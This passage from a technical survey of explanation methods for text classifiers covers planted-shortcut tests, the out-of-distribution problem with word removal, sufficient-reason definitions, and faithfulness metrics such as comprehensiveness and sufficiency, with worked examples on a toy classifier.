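Gradient times input, which was close to useless for BERT, found the single token every time. The gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy.

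A method that scored perfectly on single-token shortcuts could also do poorly on shortcuts involving two tokens. On IMDB, gradient times input dropped from 100% to 35% when the LSTM's shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context. Testing only on single tokens would have overstated the method's reliability.

Mean rank shows how bad a miss is. These figures are for IMDB, which has the longest texts. LIME used the unknown-word token, and integrated gradients used the mask baseline for BERT and the unknown-word baseline for the LSTM, both with logits.

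| Mean rank on IMDB | BERT: single, context, pair | LSTM: single, context, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 22, 50 |
| Gradient, mean | 132, 203, 206 | 152, 123, 153 |
| Gradient × input | 106, 214, 189 | 1, 212, 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 109, 83 | 1, 113, 89 |
| LIME | 2, 97, 56 | 1, 82, 40 |
| Random scores | – | 120, 161, 162 |

With BERT and the token in context, LIME ranked 77% of the special tokens in its top two, but a reader had to go down to about the 97th word to find both, farther than most people would look in a list of highlights. For the LSTM, gradient times input did worse than random here, with a mean rank of 212. One of the two tokens must often have ranked near the bottom, among the words with negative scores.

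More computation helped LIME but generally not integrated gradients. For BERT with the single-token shortcut in the toxicity data, LIME's precision rose from 67% with 100 altered texts to 98% with 1,000 and 100% with 3,000. Increasing integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference, except for some token-in-context shortcuts when the method explained probabilities.

Failures on single tokens count more clearly against a method than failures on two tokens. If one token decides the label and a method ranks it first in only 29% of cases, as gradient times input did for BERT on SST2, the method is not much use for finding shortcuts. With two tokens, the method may not be at fault. The toy classifier showed that a method whose scores must add up can correctly give "bad" a score of zero even though the label depends on it. Such a method may do the same to one of two planted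 tokens, and the test would count this as an error. The test also measures only whether a method finds the tokens that matter, so the gradient norm is not marked down for leaving out the sign, although a developer would usually want to know which label a token favours. All the results come from one training run per network, so small differences between methods may be noise.

Even a perfect ranking does not recover the rule. For the ordered pair, the best possible output highlights #0 and #1 but does not show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that token scores do not show interactions between words or the logic of the model.

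They did not test Anchors, and their measures would not suit it well. When the planted label agrees with the review, ordinary words such as "terrible" may be enough to keep the label, so an anchor without the special token would be legitimate. The ordered pair would cause a different problem because Anchors replaces words without moving them. The anchor {#0, #1} should have nearly perfect precision whether #0 or #1 comes first in the text, but it would predict label 0 in one case and label 1 in the other.

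### From planted tokens to ratings and actors' names

Invented tokens are convenient for testing, but real datasets don't contain them. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) applied the gradient norm, also used in the planted tests, to a real shortcut. It scored the tokens of many texts, kept the five highest-scoring ones in each and grouped texts with similar top tokens. In a trial with a planted two-token shortcut, one group contained all 227 planted examples and no others.

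They then applied the method to 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative. The top words in one group were almost all numbers, from ratings such as "3 out of 10". Other researchers had found this shortcut by reading reviews one at a time. In this group, 98% of reviews contained a numerical rating, compared with about 10% of the whole sample. Groupings that did not use token scores never got above 16%. Integrated gradients also did poorly, as it had in the planted tests.

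The group contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens. The gradient norm may have missed the rating in these reviews, or BERT may have relied on other words. We can't tell which from real data, though we could if the shortcut had been planted.

Planted shortcuts can also be more realistic. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the special tokens always decided the label, whereas most real shortcuts only influence it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as shortcuts in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, to classify the reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They measured the effect by swapping the names in about 10,000 test reviews.

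When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2 classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly if they mentioned the original actor, and 54% if they mentioned the "bad" one. For negative reviews, switching to the "good" actor cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points even when each name was in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label 80% of the time.

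This makes for a harder and fairer test of token scores. A name that changes the label in a third of reviews should not rank first in all of them, so a good method has to distinguish those reviews from the rest. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few of GPT-2's attention heads and built a scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution, on those heads. They report that it detects the names effectively. Because they designed it around this shortcut, it needs testing on other shortcuts before anyone can compare it fairly with general methods.

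More recent work has moved from tokens to a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate components. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, and tests whether the scores pick out the features that the edit changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time when it removed something, where chance would give 50%. The known answer is less certain here than with planted tokens, because the output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals. However, an unresponsive output is unlikely to explain why SHAP did much worse on removals, since the output responded to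 them slightly more reliably than to insertions.

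## Does the explanation change with how words are removed?

Every method that tests a word by removing it has to choose what the classifier will read instead. The choice makes no difference to the toy classifier, which ignores every word except "not" and "bad", but a neural network also responds to the substitute. Suppose we remove "not" from "The food is not bad":

| Replacement | Altered text |
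|---|---|
| deletion | The food is bad |
| unknown-word token | The food is UNK bad |
| mask token | The food is (mask) bad |
| random word | The food is Tuesday bad |
| similar word | The food is never bad |
| word proposed by a language model | The food is pretty bad |

Deleting "not" from "The food is not bad" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "food" as well would leave "The is bad". If a language model replaces "not" instead, the explanation depends on the word it chooses. "Never" preserves the meaning, so a good classifier would keep the positive label and "not" would seem unimportant. "Pretty" reverses the meaning, so the label would change and "not" would seem decisive. The language model might also propose "not" itself, which would leave the text unchanged.

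Deleting a word also moves every later word up one place, whereas replacing it with "UNK" keeps the remaining words in position. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows an example in which deleting a token disturbed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it did.

For Anchors, the replacement method also determines which new words can appear in the text. The rule {bad} had perfect precision for "The food is bad" only because deletion never adds a "not". If a language model filled the gaps and put "not" into 10% of the altered texts, the toy classifier would label those texts positive, and the rule's precision would fall to 0.9. That is below the usual threshold, so the anchor would need more words.

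This may be why anchors get longer when the replacements are realistic. The official Anchors code can replace words with BERT's suggestions instead of "UNK". Lopardo and colleagues tried this with a 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews. It took ten times as long and produced longer anchors, which matched the words their theory predicted about as well as before. However, that network only counts words, so broken grammar could not have affected its predictions.

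### The out-of-distribution problem

For a classifier trained on ordinary reviews, a review in which half the words are mask tokens is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The training data provides no information about how to classify such a review, but the classifier still returns an output for it, and removal-based explanations depend on that output.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this makes the explanations misleading. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, though, the output depends heavily on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and training settings, and on the random numbers from which training started. An explanation that uses these outputs therefore mixes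 the effects of these factors with what the model learned. Because such explanations don't match what people expect, Hase and colleagues call them "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its prediction for "good", we replace the word with the mask token and measure how much the predicted probability drops. The altered input is always a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose two such models both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the lone mask 0.5 and the other 0.9. "Good" then scores 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both may have learned the same thing about every word in the dictionary.

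Both scores correctly measure how much that model's output changes. Hase and colleagues accept this. They reject the older complaint that nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input caused a change, because for one trained model the replacement is the only thing that changed. The score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence of what the model learned about "good", but most people would read it that way.

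### How much do strange inputs matter?

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods by using each to remove the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens and measuring how often the classifier still gave the correct label. They trained ten copies each of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on two datasets, SST-2 (the film-review snippets) and SNLI (sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither).

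| Method | What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | the token stays, but no other token can attend to it | among the two best |
| Mask token | the mask token in its place | among the two best |
| Deletion | a shorter text | up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | an embedding of all zeros | up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
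| Marginalising | many texts with words proposed by a language model, whose predictions it averages | often more than 10 points below the best |

The mask token probably does well because BERT was trained to guess masked words before it was trained to classify texts, so masks are not entirely new to it. The poor result for marginalising is harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered texts are, but a language model that changes "not bad" to "pretty bad" produces a familiar sentence with the opposite meaning. If the classifier labels that sentence correctly, its answer counts as an error because it differs from the original label.

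How much the problem matters also depends on how many words a method removes. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss of accuracy for BERT classifiers on film reviews, SNLI pairs and MultiRC, a set of questions about passages of around 300 tokens.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| one token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
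| about half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

*Loss of accuracy in percentage points.*

Occlusion removes only one token at a time, and these classifiers can usually handle the resulting texts. The objection applies mainly to LIME and the default version of Anchors, which remove far more tokens.

### Predictable words score zero

One way to avoid strange inputs is to replace each word with realistic alternatives. Input marginalisation, a variant of occlusion published in 2020, uses BERT to generate replacements for a word and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by likelihood. The word's score is the difference between this average and the original output.

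Pham and colleagues found a serious flaw in averaging over BERT's replacements. When a word is easy to guess, the most likely replacement is the word itself, so the average barely differs from the original output. Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The food is … bad" with "not" 90% of the time. The toy classifier's average output is then 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 1.2, compared with the original 1.5. The attribution for "not" is therefore only 0.3, compared with 3 under deletion, even though the word's role in the classifier is the same in both cases.

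In one real example from Pham and colleagues, the phrase "hot air balloons" contradicts a second sentence about cars. BERT predicts each of the three words from the rest of the text with at least 96% confidence, and all three get attribution scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights. An explanation that stays the same when the classifier becomes random can't be describing the classifier. The flaw is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

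Across several tests, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting the word. LIME, however, gained slightly but consistently from BERT's replacements in a test that retrains the classifier without the highest-scoring words. Its scores agreed no better with human highlights. The gain fits the accuracy figures, since LIME's altered texts are much more damaged to begin with.

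### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues propose changing the classifier instead of the replacements. Their Counterfactual Training adds a copy of each training text to its batch. The copy keeps the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Incomplete texts are then no longer out of distribution.

This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. On incomplete texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost vanished. Some of the copies have misleading labels. For example, a copy of "The food is not bad" keeps its positive label even when "not" is removed. Over many texts, however, the classifier should learn how likely each label is given the remaining words, which is a sensible way to interpret a word's absence.

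The retraining also changed how well the explanations appeared to work. On SNLI, keeping only the words that Anchors chose lowered the ordinary classifier's confidence by 12 percentage points on average, and the retrained classifier's by 31. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs often push an ordinary classifier's confidence towards 0 or 1, which makes it easier to find a few words that seem to determine the label. Strange inputs also affect tests that grade explanations by removing words.

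Counterfactual Training is a good choice for developers who know before training a classifier that they will need to explain it. It doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model. For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token.

### Three kinds of sufficient reason

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason by how the rest of the text varies. Let S be the set of words in the sufficient reason and x the full text.

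- **Baseline:** the label stays the same when a fixed stand-in, such as the mask token, replaces every word outside S.
- **Probabilistic:** the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when we draw the words outside S from a stated distribution.
- **Robust:** the label stays the same for every possible replacement of the words outside S, within a stated range.

An anchor is a probabilistic sufficient reason. With a precision threshold of 0.95, δ is 0.05, and the distribution is the perturbation distribution.

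The toy classifier shows how much the three can differ. In this table, the baseline is deletion, the distribution deletes each unprotected word with probability 1/2, and the robust version allows any word in any unprotected position.

| Text | Smallest baseline reason | Smallest probabilistic reason | Smallest robust reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not bad" (positive) | no words at all | {not, bad} | {not, bad} |
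| "The food is bad" (negative) | {bad} | {bad} | the whole sentence |

The classifier labels an empty review positive, so under the baseline definition the empty set of words is sufficient for the positive label of "The food is not bad". Adding "not" makes the set insufficient, because the classifier labels "not" alone negative. Adding "bad" as well makes it sufficient again. For "The food is bad", the robust reason must include every word, since a "not" anywhere in the sentence would flip the label.

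The gap between robust and probabilistic reasons can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one worth 1,000 points and the others 1 point each, which says yes if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is present, a guaranteed yes requires the large feature and 250 small ones, so the smallest robust reason has 251 features. But if a fair coin decides each of the others, the large feature alone gives a yes with a probability above 0.999999. For most purposes the shorter explanation is better, but its reliability depends entirely on the coin-flip assumption. If the small features tended to be absent together in real data, the large feature alone would fail to give a yes far more often than once in a million cases.

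### How hard is it to find the smallest one?

Short explanations are easier to read, so researchers usually look for the smallest sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline reason for a neural network is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of features. The probabilistic and robust versions belong to complexity classes that researchers believe are harder still. For robust reasons, even checking one proposed set is difficult, because a single replacement that changes the prediction rules the set out.

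Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard in the worst case. For baseline and probabilistic reasons over n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set at most n^c times as large as the smallest, for any exponent c below 1. With 100 features and c = 0.99, that factor is about 95, so even a guarantee too weak to be useful is hard to achieve.

The smallest strict reason is easier to find for some simpler classifiers. For a linear classifier, we can sort the features by how much they help the label and add them in that order until the label is certain. The probabilistic version is hard to solve exactly because computing the exact probability is itself hard, but Subercaseaux and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers that allows a small error in the probability. Their example is a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants and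 would hardly care if it held for 94.9997%. Even with this error allowed, the problem remains hard for decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret.

These theorems are little guide to how well Anchors works on a film review, which only experiments can show. They concern methods that must find the smallest set, or provably come close to it, for every possible network and input. Anchors has no such guarantee, and a real classifier may be much easier than the contrived networks in the proofs. Anchors also needs only an estimate of each rule's precision, and about 740 random samples give one that is within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however long the text is. Bassan and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to the running time of such heuristics.

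### The same anchors under two replacements

Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors on BERT classifiers for IMDB film reviews and SNLI, then tested the words it selected by replacing all the other tokens, either with random tokens or with the mask token. They also tested a version of Anchors that tries similar words during its search, and a rival method, sufficient input subsets (SIS), that looks for small sufficient sets.

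| | Share of text kept | Sufficient with random tokens | Sufficient with masks | Over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: Anchors | 1.1% | 89% | 40% | 20% |
| IMDB: Anchors, similar words | 1.2% | 89% | 23% | 12% |
| IMDB: SIS | 22.6% | 89% | 98% | 0% |
| SNLI: Anchors | 10% | 35% | 40% | 4% |
| SNLI: Anchors, similar words | 18% | 29% | 34% | 10% |
| SNLI: SIS | 12.7% | 45% | 49% | 0% |

In a 200-token review, 1.1% is about two tokens. On IMDB, anchors this short kept the label in 89% of cases when the rest of the review was random, but in only 40% when it was masked. IMDB has two labels, so guessing would match the original label half the time. A review that is almost entirely masked seems to get a label that has little to do with the anchor, as one would expect from Hase and colleagues' argument. SNLI has three labels, about equally common, so guessing would match about 33% of the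 time, and anchors did barely better than that in either test.

These results are consistent with Anchors' guarantee, which covers only the perturbation distribution used in the search. By default, the search replaces about half of the unprotected words, while these tests replaced all of them. But someone who reads "these words are enough for a positive label" is unlikely to realize that the claim assumes about half of the other words are still there.

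Anchors was also slow, failing to finish within ten minutes on a fifth of the IMDB reviews. The reported average of 22 seconds must exclude those reviews, because they alone would push the average above two minutes. The figures for size and sufficiency probably exclude them too, and so describe the easier reviews.

SIS never ran out of time and was much more reliable on masked IMDB reviews, but it kept about 20 times as much of the text as Anchors did. On SNLI, where the two methods kept similar amounts, SIS did somewhat better in both tests but still failed about half the time.

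A user of Anchors can run a similar check with little extra work. After the search, they can keep the anchor's words, replace all the others first with masks and then with random or proposed words, and see whether the label stays the same. If it stays the same under only one kind of replacement, the anchor's precision should always be reported with the type of replacement used.

### A classifier that selects its own reasons

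Bassan and colleagues' own method, sufficient subset training (SST), builds the explanation into the classifier. The network has two outputs, the label and a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and the explanation consists of the tokens whose number is at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each text twice, the second time with the unselected tokens replaced. Training minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

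L_pred penalises wrong labels, L_faith penalises a change of label on the second pass, and L_card penalises large selections. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms. Without L_card, the network could select the whole text, which is always sufficient.

| | Share of text kept | Sufficient under the replacement used in training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, masks | 29% | 98% |
| IMDB, random tokens | 50% | 96% |
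| SNLI, masks | 39% | 96% |
| SNLI, random tokens | 54% | 95% |

SST produces an explanation in about a thousandth of a second and lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, though training takes twice as much computation. Bassan and colleagues conclude that its selections are much more faithful than those of Anchors and SIS. But SST's selections are also much larger, and a larger set is more likely to be sufficient whatever method chose it. Half of a film review is about 100 tokens, and a selection that long explains very little to a reader.

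Some of the larger selections may also be arbitrary. In an experiment with images of digits, Bassan and colleagues found that when ξ was close to zero, the selection settled at about 50% of the input. They attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which selects an arbitrary half of the features when training hardly changes the explanation output. The two text models trained with random tokens selected 50% and 54%. Arbitrary selection could explain these figures, but so could the difficulty of the test, since random replacements might require many tokens to be selected.

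The comparison also involves different classifiers. Anchors and SIS explained ordinary BERT models, while SST explained models trained to keep the same prediction when most of the text is missing. A high score for SST shows that such a model can be built, but not that SST found better reasons for the ordinary model's predictions. An auditor can't use SST to examine a classifier already in use.

### Realistic texts and the bias of the generator

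Another group of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and aims for better altered texts. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, point out that deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which is unlike the text a classifier normally receives. Having a language model paraphrase the review freely instead may change the vocabulary, grammar and tone all at once, so nobody could tell which change affected the label.

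LIME-LLM therefore decides in advance which words to keep and has a language model fill only the gaps. It produces 20 texts per explanation. The language model is instructed to preserve the label in half of them and to change it in the other half. Mihaila and colleagues compared the resulting scores with words that people had marked as important. They measured the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

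| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The improvement over LIME is large, but it is in plausibility and not necessarily in faithfulness. The method may also favour the expected answer, because it is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. It then instructs the language model to replace them with words that push the label the other way. The explanation might therefore be full of sentiment words even if the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host". The scores also change with the language model, even when the classifier stays the same. Safety filters can interfere too. An earlier method based on free paraphrase failed on 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because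 the language model refused to write them.

In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) object to using any text generator, because this explains one black box with another that may be even more complicated. Their alternative, XPROB, edits real texts by explicit rules. It starts with texts from a collection that resemble the one to explain but have the opposite label. It then inserts the original text's words one at a time, putting each where it best fits the neighbouring words, based on how often such combinations occur in the collection. To explain "The food is not bad", it might start from "The service was awful" and produce "The food was awful" and then "The food was not awful". It keeps all the intermediate texts and, like LIME, fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs.

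Cai and colleagues tested their objection directly by running XPROAX, an explainer that relies on a generator, with two generators that had the same network structure and differed only in their training. They then masked the words XPROAX identified as supporting the label and inserted words it identified as opposing it. The classifier's confidence fell by an average of 0.57 with one generator and 0.33 with the other, the latter slightly less than with LIME. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", the weaker generator produced unrelated neighbours such as "where s to the point?".

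XPROB lowered confidence by 0.58 in the same test and took about a second per explanation, compared with several seconds for XPROAX. It also depends on an outside collection of texts, and the drop was 0.48 with 2,000 texts and 0.59 with 80,000. Anyone can inspect the collection and the editing rules, which is an advantage over a neural generator. The texts XPROB generates are less realistic than intended. In these experiments it considered only one word on either side of each insertion, and its output included "desserts were the very bland". Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that inserting opposing words makes it easier to reverse the label, which gives XPROB an advantage over LIME in this test.

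If fluent texts rarely change the classifier's output, they also reveal little about what the label depends on. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tested five methods of rewriting a text to change a BERT classifier's label. The methods based on large language models wrote the most natural texts but often failed to change the label, while older methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words usually succeeded.

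*Noiser* (2025) adds small, bounded noise to the tokens' embeddings instead of replacing words, and scores each token by how the model's prediction changes. Keeping the noise small should keep the input close to the data the model was trained on. But a slightly altered embedding of "not" still mostly represents "not", so the score, like a gradient, measures sensitivity to small changes and may differ from the effect of removing the word.

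## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Most tests of faithfulness also remove words. If an explanation highlights the words that a prediction depends on, deleting them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. These tests don't require planting a shortcut in the training data, so anyone can run them on a classifier that is already trained.

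In their guidelines for these tests, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using people's opinions of an explanation and warn against comparing the highlighted words with those that people marked as evidence for the correct label. Classifiers make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should look wrong. Developers who call their classifier "inherently interpretable" should run the same tests as everyone else, because that description is a claim that needs checking.

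Jacovi and Goldberg want degrees of faithfulness instead of a pass or fail because any simplified explanation is wrong for some input, and a critic who searches long enough will find it. If one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail, and the results would not help anyone choose between them. They suggest grading a method separately for each kind of model and task, or for each region of inputs. A method might then be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

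Removal tests depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" lists this assumption without endorsing it. The toy classifier violates it because "not" lowers the score of a neutral review but raises the score of a review that contains "bad".

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

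The two most widely used measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for text x, and let R be the set of words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

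High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that removing the selected words lowers the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how far that probability falls when only the selected words remain. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.

We apply these measures to the toy classifier's probability of "positive" for "The food is not bad". That probability is 0.818 for the full sentence, 0.378 with only "not", 0.182 with only "bad" and 0.622 with neither word.

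| Selected words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.635 | 0.440 |
| "bad" | 0.440 | 0.635 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.195 | 0 |
| "food" | 0 | 0.195 |
| all five words | 0.195 | 0 |

The classifier's label depends entirely on the pair "not" and "bad", which has perfect sufficiency. Yet the pair's comprehensiveness is less than a third of that of "not" alone. Deleting "not" leaves "The food is bad", which the classifier classifies as clearly negative. Deleting both words leaves "The food is", which it still labels positive. Comprehensiveness is therefore highest when removing a selection leaves evidence for the opposite label, and adding that evidence to the selection lowers the score.

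DeYoung and colleagues intended comprehensiveness to test whether an explanation includes all the words needed for the prediction. In this example, however, "not" alone scores best even though it omits a needed word. The measure fails here because the two words interact. Strange inputs don't explain the failure, since the toy classifier handles incomplete sentences well.

In the table, "food" also has better sufficiency than "not", although it has no effect on the classifier's output, because the classifier rates a review that says only "not" as more negative than an empty one. Selecting the whole sentence scores exactly as well as selecting the right pair, because neither formula takes length into account.

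A normalised version of sufficiency, which *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes, makes the scores easier to read by comparing them with a blank input. If S is 1 minus the sufficiency gap (counting negative gaps as zero) and S₀ is the same quantity for the blank input, the normalised score is

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

With the empty text as the blank input, the pair scores 1, "food" scores 0 and "not" scores −1.26. These numbers are more sensible, but the normalisation can't fix comprehensiveness, because the problem there is the ranking.

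### Removing words in order of their scores

Attribution methods give each token a score, so a tester must decide how many tokens count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues take as many of the top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. They also offer a measure that needs no single cut-off, usually called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averages the drops in probability. The sufficiency version averages the drops after keeping the top tokens and removing the rest.

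For a five-word sentence, we can remove one word at a time and average over all six stages, from the full text to the empty one.

| Order of importance | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, then the others | 0.236 | 0.106 | 0.130 |
| not, then the others, bad last | 0.456 | 0.326 | 0.130 |
| bad, not, then the others | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.065 |
| the others, then not, bad last | 0.138 | 0.203 | −0.065 |

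The ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness puts "bad" last, below "The" and "is". Researchers sometimes subtract the sufficiency area from the comprehensiveness area to get one overall score, but here that gives the sensible ranking and the absurd one the same score.

These areas also can't settle which of the methods from earlier sections is better. Occlusion scores "not" at 3 and "bad" at 2, so it produces the first ranking in the table. Shapley values give "bad" a zero, the same as "food", so where "bad" ranks after "not" depends on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, Shapley values average 0.346 on comprehensiveness and 0.216 on sufficiency, which is better than occlusion on comprehensiveness, worse on sufficiency and equal on the difference. Both methods' scores are correct by their own definitions, so which one a developer calls more faithful depends only on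 the measure they used.

The measures do carry some information on real classifiers. DeYoung and colleagues reported area scores for three methods and for random rankings. The table shows three of their datasets: film reviews, claims checked against a source text (FEVER), and sentence pairs (e-SNLI). Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
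| Attention | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.105, 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.437, 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058, 0.330 | 0.034, 0.122 | 0.081, 0.487 |

LIME has the best score in every column. The random row is needed to see that attention is no better than chance on FEVER and that its sufficiency on e-SNLI is worse than chance. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and their own measures a starting point.

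### The choice of measure can decide the winner

Calculating a measure such as comprehensiveness requires only the classifier, the text and the explanation, so a program can search directly for the explanation with the best score, as Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They used a beam search to look for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They compared this search with five ordinary methods on a film-review classifier, using sentences that average 19 words.

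| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label flips when the top word goes | Share of words removed before the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
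| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

Occlusion ranks first in the third column, and Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat it on that test. This is because the test deletes one word and checks the label, and occlusion finds the word whose deletion lowers the probability most. When the test removes many words in sequence, occlusion drops to fourth among the five ordinary methods.

LIME has a similar advantage under infidelity, another common measure. Infidelity is the average squared error when the token scores are used to predict how much random alterations to the text will change the output. LIME fits its scores to the outputs for altered texts, which is nearly the same calculation. In the toy classifier, if all combinations of deleting "not" and "bad" are equally likely, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 1.67 and 0.67. LIME's default settings give 1.6 and 0.6.

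Infidelity also depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If the test deletes only one word at a time, occlusion's scores of 3 and 2 predict every change in s exactly, while the Shapley values of 1 and 0 have an average squared error of 4. If the test uses all four combinations of keeping or deleting the two words equally often, occlusion's error rises to 4 and the Shapley values' error falls to 2. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

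Zhou and Shah found little sign that tuning explanations to one measure makes them do badly on others. Their beam search did well on most of the other measures, and it kept its lead when they randomly shuffled its rankings a little. It also found planted words about as well as LIME did. With a beam of one, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Zhou and Shah recommend the search to anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the standard.

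That recommendation is sound only if the standard is, and tests with planted words give some reason to doubt the standard. In the same study, the gradient norm had the worst comprehensiveness of any method except random ranking. But when Zhou and Shah inserted whole sentences that determined the label, the gradient norm ranked 70% to 77% of the inserted words at the top, not far behind LIME's 72% to 84%. In the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, it was the best method overall for BERT. Much of the mismatch probably arises because the norm has no sign. It gives high scores to words that count against the label as well as to words that support it, and deleting the opposing words raises the label's probability, which lowers comprehensiveness. A developer who wants to find every influential word would reject a useful method if they judged it by comprehensiveness.

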